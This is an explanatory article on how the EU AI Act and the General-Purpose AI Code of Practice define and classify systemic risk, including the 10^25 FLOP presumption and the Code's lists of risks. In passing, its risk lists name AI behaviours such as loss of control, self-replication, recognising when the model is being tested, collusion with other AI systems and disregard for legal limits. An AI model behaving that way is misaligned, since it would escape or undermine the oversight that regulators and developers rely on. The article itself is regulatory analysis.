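# Systemic Risk in the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

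## What are the AI Act and the Code of Practice, and whom do they bind?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a separate, voluntary document that describes one way for makers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to meet their duties under the Act. Every company that places such a model on the EU market must obey the Act, but the Code's commitments apply only to companies that sign it.

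Summaries of the Act usually start with a pyramid that ranks AI systems, mostly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page puts banned practices such as social scoring at the top, followed by high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, then limited risk, then minimal or no risk. Systemic risk belongs to Chapter V of the Act, which deals with models, so it is not a level of this pyramid.

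### Models and systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system with a user interface, accounts and filters, and the GPT model inside it produces the text. OpenAI also sells other firms access to its models for their own products.

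Under the Act, a firm that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider". If such a firm puts a GPT model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool is a high-risk system. The firm is responsible for the tool, and OpenAI is responsible for the model. The "high-risk" label for systems and the "systemic risk" label for models are independent. For example, a model with systemic risk can be part of a harmless recipe app, and a small program that only scores exams can be a high-risk system.

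Article 3 sets no numerical threshold for how general a model has to be, so the Commission set one in guidelines. *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission statement reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, gives the criteria as more than 10^23 floating-point operations of training and the ability to generate language. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total is a common measure of how much computation was used to train a model.

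The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or paid. It doesn't matter where the provider is based, because "placing on the market" means first making the model available in the Union. Models still in research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition.

The AI Act applies even to a company that never offers its model itself, only its own product with the model inside. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that building a model into one's own system and putting that system into service also places the model on the market. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception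 does not cover models with systemic risk.

Firms that adapt someone else's model usually do not count as providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines states that not every modification or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) creates a new model, so a firm that modifies a model does not automatically take on all of a provider's duties.

### The duties for all models and the extra duties for a few

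Article 53 of the Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request (*Article 53*, in the copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit). The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, and under Article 3, references to the Office mean the Commission. Providers must also give downstream providers information about the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

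Article 53 largely requires providers to keep and share records, and Article 55 adds duties only for models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also, in the wording of Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Those risks may stem from the model's development, sale or use. Providers must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

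Few companies are in this position. Article 51 places a model in the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 51*). The experts who wrote the Code's chapter on systemic risk assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under Article 55. Their examples in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

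### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves open what counts as a good evaluation or a sufficient safeguard, and the Code fills in that detail. The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to chair the drafting. Over nine months and several drafts, they took comments from providers, civil society and other experts. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55.

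The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists the ten commitments in the Safety and Security Chapter. A signatory first writes a framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Before the model reaches the market, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on these steps. The remaining commitments concern security, responsibilities within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than another model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

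The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but the Code's own objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that follows every measure could therefore still, in principle, be in breach of the Act. European harmonised standards would carry more weight. *Article 55*, a guide to that article of the Act, explains that a provider that meets such a standard is presumed to conform to the Act to the extent that the standard covers its obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says the Code will serve until those standards come into effect.

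Companies sign for practical reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission focuses on monitoring whether providers that adhere to the Code are following it. Other providers have to demonstrate compliance with the Act by other adequate means and explain to the AI Office why those means suffice, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a reference point even for companies that reject it. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the text at least every two years.

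As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The list had 28 names in April 2026, but by September eight of them were gone and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The number of signatories does not show how many companies have a model with systemic risk, because a provider without one can also sign the whole Code.

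xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, saying that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went far beyond the Act's scope (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. It has since accepted a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). That code has more than 180 signatories and does not cover systemic risk. Refusing to sign the General-Purpose AI Code is legal, but Articles 53 and 55 of the Act apply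 to Meta's models as they do to other companies' models.

### Dates and fines

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Under a transitional rule, Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

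The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The larger figures often quoted in the press, €35 million or 7 percent, apply to practices the Act bans. Both fines are for breaching the Act, so a company that breaks a promise in the Code without breaching the Act owes no fine.

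The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. It did not change the dates for the rules for general-purpose AI models, although news coverage in 2026 often described the Act as postponed.

### Risk, and three ways of sorting it

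Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, but gives no formula for combining them. For example, a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, so a regulator who multiplies probability by severity would rank them equally. Many people would worry more about the second, and the definition does not rule out ranking it higher.

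The probability of harm is harder to establish than its severity, because a new model may create dangers for which there is no record of past accidents. The recitals of the official *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, invoke the precautionary principle for such cases. Where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment, signatories accept that they should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. This helps them notice a risk early, but it does not tell them its probability.

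Probability and severity measure the size of a risk, but a list of risks also needs a way to distinguish one kind from another. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and scramble its records, so surgeons cancel operations and patients die.

Sorting risks by harm means grouping them by who or what gets hurt, so this case belongs under patients' lives and health. The same group includes a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of medicine, although the two cases have almost nothing in common technically. Sorting by harm keeps attention on what the law is supposed to protect, but it gives an engineer little idea of what to test.

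A hazard is the event or condition that can cause harm, here the attack on the network. Classifying by hazard groups the hospital case with attacks on banks and power stations, including attacks in which nobody dies. This is convenient for a security team, which can block an attack without knowing whom it would have harmed.

The third method is to measure what the model can do, in this case how well it finds and exploits flaws in software. Testers can do this before release, when there is no attacker or victim yet. But the same skill helps the hospital's own staff find and repair flaws. A high score therefore does not prove that harm is likely or that it would be severe, and the Act defines risk in terms of both.

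The EU text uses all three methods, though without these labels. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) refers first to high-impact capabilities and then lists harms, such as negative effects on public health or fundamental rights. Hazards appear in the definition of a serious incident, which separates the incident or malfunction from the death or damage it leads to. They also appear in the Code's four specified risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation), most of which are named after events or actions. The hospital attack would come under cyber offence in the Code and under public health and safety in the Act, and it would count as a systemic risk only if it were specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

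## How does the AI Act define systemic risk?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects that have occurred or can reasonably be foreseen in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model's developer to the firms that build products on it and on to their customers.

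### The four conditions

The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities excludes many serious dangers. If a three-year-old model could write the code for an attack on a hospital network just as well as the newest one, the danger does not come from the most advanced capabilities, even if it threatens many patients. The Act does not specify how much the newest models must add to a danger for it to qualify. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three readings of "specific to", and the choice between them matters most for discrimination.

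The impact must fall on the Union market. Deaths, attacks and violations of rights come after the words "due to", so grammatically they are causes of a market impact and do not make a risk systemic on their own. Read literally, the definition might not cover the risk that a model helps a government agency find and intimidate journalists' sources, because this would affect hardly any company's business, even though it would be a grave violation of fundamental rights.

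Hacker and colleagues see two ways to read "Union market". The narrow reading covers only economic and commercial interests. It has some support in the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. The broad reading treats the market as a creation of law, including fundamental rights, so a large-scale violation of rights harms the market even if prices don't change. They prefer the broad reading but concede that the wording does not settle the matter, because someone still has to show a market impact separately. The broad reading makes better sense of the sentence, because the mention of fundamental rights would have almost no effect under the narrow one.

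The European Commission has paraphrased the definition in two different ways. Its questions and answers on the Act describe systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm", without mentioning the market. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, leave out the harms and describe systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the Union market.

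Because the definition puts "or" between reach and negative effects, a model's reach can replace the five kinds of negative effect, but it cannot replace the link to high-impact capabilities. If thousands of European firms run their customer service on one model and it fails for two days, the market impact is large because of the model's reach, even though nobody's health or rights suffer. This outage fits the wording on reach but probably not the rest of the definition. An equally popular but weaker model would have caused the same stoppage, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Popularity without any possible harm would not count either, since Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of harm.

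The condition that a risk can spread along the value chain fits some risks much better than others. If a model has a hidden security flaw, every product that contains the model may inherit it. But a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen needs only one account with one chatbot, and the disease then spreads from person to person, not along the value chain. A strict reader could conclude that such a risk falls outside the definition, although biological weapons are among the dangers that the legislators had most clearly in mind. On a looser reading, the risk qualifies because many products can pass on the capability to help, even if each attack uses only one of them.

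The definition is also grammatically ambiguous. The words about propagation could apply to the risk as a whole or only to the negative effects mentioned just before them. On the second reading, a risk based on reach would not have to propagate. Hacker and colleagues treat propagation as a condition for every systemic risk, and they say the Code does too.

### The examples in Recital 110

Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls the Act's recitals nonbinding but clarifying. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

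The recital then lists dangers that international approaches have identified. These include deliberate misuse, loss of control over a model, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities. Others are models that interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves or train other models, as well as harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. The last example is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

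Weapons and cyber-attacks meet the specificity condition fairly well, because a new model may help people do things that older models could not. Discriminatory content fits badly, because older and smaller models produce it too, as do models that were never considered frontier models. Hacker and colleagues point to the non-frontier image models that people have used to create fake nude pictures of real women. The same objection applies to false content and to much of the harm to privacy.

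Other examples may not have a large enough impact to fit the definition. The recital includes bias with risks "to individuals, communities or societies", but a risk to individuals does not necessarily have a significant impact on the market of the whole Union. A chain reaction that affects only one city may not have one either. A model that copies itself to other computers is also hard to fit into the definition, but because it spreads without any help from the value chain.

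Recital 110 also describes systemic risk as a matter of degree. The risk increases "with model capabilities and model reach" and depends on factors such as reliability, fairness, access to tools, how the provider releases the model and whether users can remove its guardrails. By these criteria, an older model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards might be more dangerous than a more capable one behind a well-guarded interface. Article 3(65) does not allow for this comparison, because it defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

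The examples therefore do not automatically count as systemic risks, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot add a case that the article excludes. A more cautious reading is that each example shows a field in which a systemic risk may arise, and that the particular risk still has to meet the definition.

### "The most advanced models"

The definition of systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at or above the level "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This level is relative to other models. In its guidelines, the European Commission confirms that it does not read the level as fixed and expects it to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission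 bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under Article 3(64), a model can lose its high-impact capabilities without changing, because they are judged against those of the most advanced models. Suppose the leading models solve 60 percent of a set of difficult tasks and another model also solves 60 percent, so it has high-impact capabilities. If the leading models solve 90 percent a year later and this model still solves 60 percent, it no longer qualifies, although it can do everything it could before and would still be useful to a criminal. Better defences may have reduced the danger in the meantime, but the definition does not take that into account.

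Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that when progress slows and many models reach a similar level, it is unclear which are the most advanced. The Act also does not specify how many models belong to the leading group, or how to treat a model that leads in programming but trails in biology.

There are reasonable arguments for a relative standard, but they support adding new models to the class, not removing old ones whose dangers have stayed the same. Nobody has experience with what the newest models can do, and *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only once it is on the market. A list of dangerous skills written in 2023 would also have become outdated quickly.

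### Which models are in the class

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, while Article 51 sets out which models fall under the extra duties. A model does so if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to them. Neither condition mentions health, safety, rights or society. A provider can tell from its model's capabilities alone whether it must assess systemic risks, but it needs Article 3(65) to find out which risks to assess.

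Harm becomes relevant again under an exception in the European Commission's *Article 52*. A provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the condition on capabilities. The guidelines describe two ways to do this. The provider can show that the model does not have high-impact capabilities, for example because its benchmark results are well below those of the leading models. Or it can accept that the model has these capabilities and show that it still presents no systemic risks. The guidelines give no example of a model for which the second argument would succeed.

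The European Commission and its academic critics disagree about whether safeguards can keep a model out of the systemic-risk class. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone cannot be enough to qualify a model, because the class would then include a model with near-perfect guardrails that poses no real systemic risk. The Commission rejects safeguards as a reason for exclusion because, in its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider deals with them.

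Article 52 gives the critics some support, because it lets providers argue about whether a model poses systemic risk, which would be pointless if capabilities alone decided the matter. But the Commission has the better argument on safeguards. A filter that someone can switch off or break is hard to describe as a characteristic of the model. If a good filter removed a model from the systemic-risk class, the provider would also no longer have a duty under Article 55 to keep the filter working.

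A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A notification can therefore arrive before the model exists. The provider must include any arguments against classification in the notification, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers those arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

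The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII. Kierans and colleagues list most of them: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used for training, the types of input and output, and results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks. The criteria also include the model's impact on the market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This figure only establishes the model's reach, so the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what, apart from this figure and the number of parameters, would lead the Commission to designate a model.

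The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and only for reasons that have arisen since then. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Popular models with modest capabilities

Recital 111 and Article 51 differ on whether a model's reach is enough to classify it as presenting systemic risk. According to the recital, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A very popular model of average ability would then qualify. Under Article 51, such a model qualifies only if the Commission decides that its impact is equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the Act does not explain how to compare an impact with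 a capability.

The article takes precedence, so a popular model stays outside the class until the Commission acts. If the Commission does designate one, the provider must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" under Article 55, but Article 3(65) limits these to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model may lack. Taken literally, the law would then place a model in the class "with systemic risk" although none of its risks meets the definition. A court would probably look for a reading that gives the designation some effect, for example by accepting an equivalent impact as a substitute for high-impact capabilities in Article 3(65) too. The Commission already leans towards this reading in its questions and answers, which include "other models that have an equivalent impact" in their description of systemic risk.

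### The compute presumption

Because capabilities are difficult to compare, Article 51(2) uses computation as a shortcut, with its presumption for models above 10^25 FLOP. For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

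Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose parameters anyone can download, has 405 billion of them. Each token of its training text therefore took about 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 × 10^12, operations. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates the model's total at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press. Dividing the total by the operations per token gives about 15.6 trillion tokens:

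6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is thus almost four times the threshold. The model would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training.

A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it achieves. One example in the guidelines uses the H100, a common chip for training AI, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes each chip achieves half of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

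The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The margin does not change whether Llama 3 405B exceeds the threshold.

What to include in the total is partly a matter of choice. As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 examples of artificial training text and keeps only the best 10, it counts the computation used to generate all 100, unless the text is publicly accessible. It does not have to count safety testing or failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned.

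Another exception concerns distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The computation used to train the larger "parent" model does not count toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a parent with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of text, and a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, and training on it takes about 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about a fifth of the threshold, no matter how much computation the parent's training took or how much of its ability the smaller model acquires.

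A firm that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new model. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the new one is too. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute than this, although Recital 110 lists the removal of guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk.

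### How good is the proxy?

The main advantage of training compute is that a company can estimate it before training, whereas it can test capabilities only afterwards. Training compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure. In the guidelines' examples, a language model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its provider used about eleven times as much text.

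The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and Recital 111 describes it as only one of the relevant approximations. Better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations, so the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to rises over time. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model just below the threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

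Hacker and colleagues argue more broadly that the threshold may miss smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that hardly anyone depends on. Their criticism would apply even if training compute measured capabilities perfectly, because it concerns where and how people use a model. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider some of these circumstances, but only one model at a time.

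### When the threshold and the definition diverge

The 10^25 threshold stays the same until someone changes it, while the capabilities of the most advanced models keep rising. Eventually, a model will meet one test but not the other.

| Model | Matches the most advanced models? | More than 10^25 FLOP? | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship model | Yes | Yes | In the class, and the provider must notify the Commission |
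| Older large model | No longer | Yes | Still presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| New and very efficient model | Yes | No | In the class, but without the presumption |
| Popular model of average ability | No | No | In the class only if the Commission designates it |

The efficient model has high-impact capabilities, so it belongs to the class and its provider has the extra duties from the start. The wording of Article 52 also requires the provider to notify the Commission. But according to the guidelines, providers currently have to notify only if their model meets the compute threshold or is a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission may therefore have to find the efficient model itself, and can then designate it.

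Llama 3 405B shows the opposite problem. Newer models have overtaken it since Meta released it in 2024, but its training compute will always be about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the transitional rule for older models, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Meta waited until then to notify the Commission, it could argue that the model had long since left the frontier, because the Commission considers whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification".

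A provider that notified the Commission when its model was new has no equally clear way to have the model removed from the class later. Article 52 lets providers submit arguments with the notification and provides for reassessment of designated models, but it has no procedure for a model that was classified through the threshold and is now outdated. Under the moving target that Hacker and colleagues describe, such a model would leave the class, but the presumption keeps it there. Keeping it there is useful because the model is still dangerous. However, the provider must then assess systemic risks that are hard to reconcile with the definition in Article 3(65), because the model's capabilities no longer count as high-impact.

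### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which lets it change limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, with lower priority for the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an MLex report on an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi called the threshold outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). He wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments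 had urged one, and that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the changes from the Digital Omnibus, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring it closer to the frontier, but the presumption would no longer cover Llama 3 405B, even though nothing about the model or its users would have changed. The Commission would then have to show that such a model has high-impact capabilities or an equivalent impact, whereas now the provider has to show that it does not.

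Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models fall under Article 55. It would define systemic risk by the scale and severity of harm, whichever model causes it, and select models using criteria such as computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. Legislators could then limit the duties to a few large providers, to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement, without implying that smaller models are harmless. The Commission could not make this change through its powers under Articles 51 and 52, which cover only the thresholds, the indicators and the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the definition in Article 3(65).

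## How does the Code turn the definition into a list of risks?

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, but a company testing a model needs a list of specific risks. Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a signatory draws up that list. The signatory identifies systemic risks itself, starting from the five kinds of harm in the Act. It also adds the four specified systemic risks from Appendix 1.4, without checking whether they meet the definition.

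A signatory must use both of these methods, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) calls "two approaches". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess the four specified risks and should also identify others. A company that tests only for weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and manipulation has not completed Measure 2.1.

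### Compiling the candidates

In its own search, the provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic, analyses the nature and sources of each one, and then decides which are systemic.

The candidate risks come from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Article 3(65) lists the same five. The types can overlap, so a provider doesn't have to decide whether an attack on a hospital belongs under public health or public security.

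Almost any harm fits under one of these headings, so the examples in the appendix give more guidance. They include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. Some, such as non-human welfare and the concentration of power, go beyond the examples in Recital 110 of the Act. The last group covers illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, "including" child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. According to the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory has to consider both kinds of material when it compiles its candidate risks.

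Appendix 1.1 has no heading for risks that come from a model's reach alone, although Article 3(65) treats reach as an alternative to the five kinds of negative effect. A provider concerned about a two-day failure of a model used by thousands of customer-service desks would probably have to list the failure as a risk to economic security.

The provider has to base its list on evidence. Measure 3.1 suggests literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts and with people the models affect. The provider must also take into account serious incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore make signatories consider a risk by publishing a warning about it, but each signatory decides whether that risk is systemic.

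### Essential and contributing characteristics

The provider analyses the nature of a candidate risk using Appendix 1.2, which separates "essential" from "contributing" characteristics. The three essential characteristics repeat the conditions in Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can propagate across the value chain.

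A provider identifies candidate risks by considering possible harms, then uses the first essential characteristic to remove those that have too little to do with the most advanced capabilities. How many it removes depends on how strictly it reads "specific to" in that characteristic.

The Chairs and Vice-Chairs who wrote the chapter read the definition strictly. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced on an unofficial website in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They wanted the Commission to publish enforcement priorities making clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

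Legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's vice-president for technology about an earlier draft of the Code. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks that the most impactful providers must assess and mitigate.

The wording of Article 3(65) supports the Chairs. It lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and it doesn't exempt them from the link to capabilities. But the Act doesn't specify how much a frontier model has to add to a danger, and the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, last updated in July 2026, don't explain how to test this.

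The six contributing characteristics make a risk more worrying. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or reach. It may materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or be hard to reverse. A few people or events may be enough to cause disproportionate damage. The Code doesn't specify how many of these characteristics a risk should have or how to weigh them, but the labels "essential" and "contributing" imply that a contributing characteristic can't replace an essential one.

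A risk can grow with a model's capabilities without being specific to high-impact capabilities. More capable models write more convincing fraudulent emails, so the risk of fraud grows with capabilities. But if an older model already writes emails that deceive most victims, much of that risk isn't specific to the newest models.

Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by interpreting it in good faith, in light of both the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk. A harm that any model could cause may be grave and likely but still fall outside that definition. Because the glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence, the recital can't bring such a harm back onto the list. But if it is unclear whether frontier capabilities add enough to a danger, the severity of the harm is a reason to include it.

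### Where a risk comes from

The provider also analyses the sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances that may give rise to systemic risk, and the list is open-ended.

The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-term planning, automating AI research, controlling physical systems and recognising when someone is testing the model. The propensities include discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's protected interests. The third group includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and how easily an attacker can remove the model's guardrails.

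Sources from all three groups can combine in one risk. A model that can break into computer networks can't attack a hospital if it runs on an isolated computer. The danger increases if the provider connects the model to the internet, and increases again if the model tends to ignore legal limits when pursuing a goal and no human checks its actions. The capability is the same in each case, so a test of capability alone wouldn't measure the difference in risk.

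The European Commission uses the appendix this way in its preliminary guidance on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It points providers to the entries on autonomous operation, long-term planning, access to tools, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker called the lists "pretty state-of-the-art" and the best they had seen.

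The Code's list of capabilities is not fully consistent. Most entries are skills that a tester could try to measure, but one covers capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". That entry describes a harm, so the tester has to work out which skills lead to it.

The long list of sources also doesn't widen the definition. Appendix 1.3 lists discriminatory bias as a propensity, and Appendix 1.1 gives non-discrimination as an example, so a provider has two reasons to examine discrimination. But a risk of discrimination is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

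### A worked example: non-consensual intimate images

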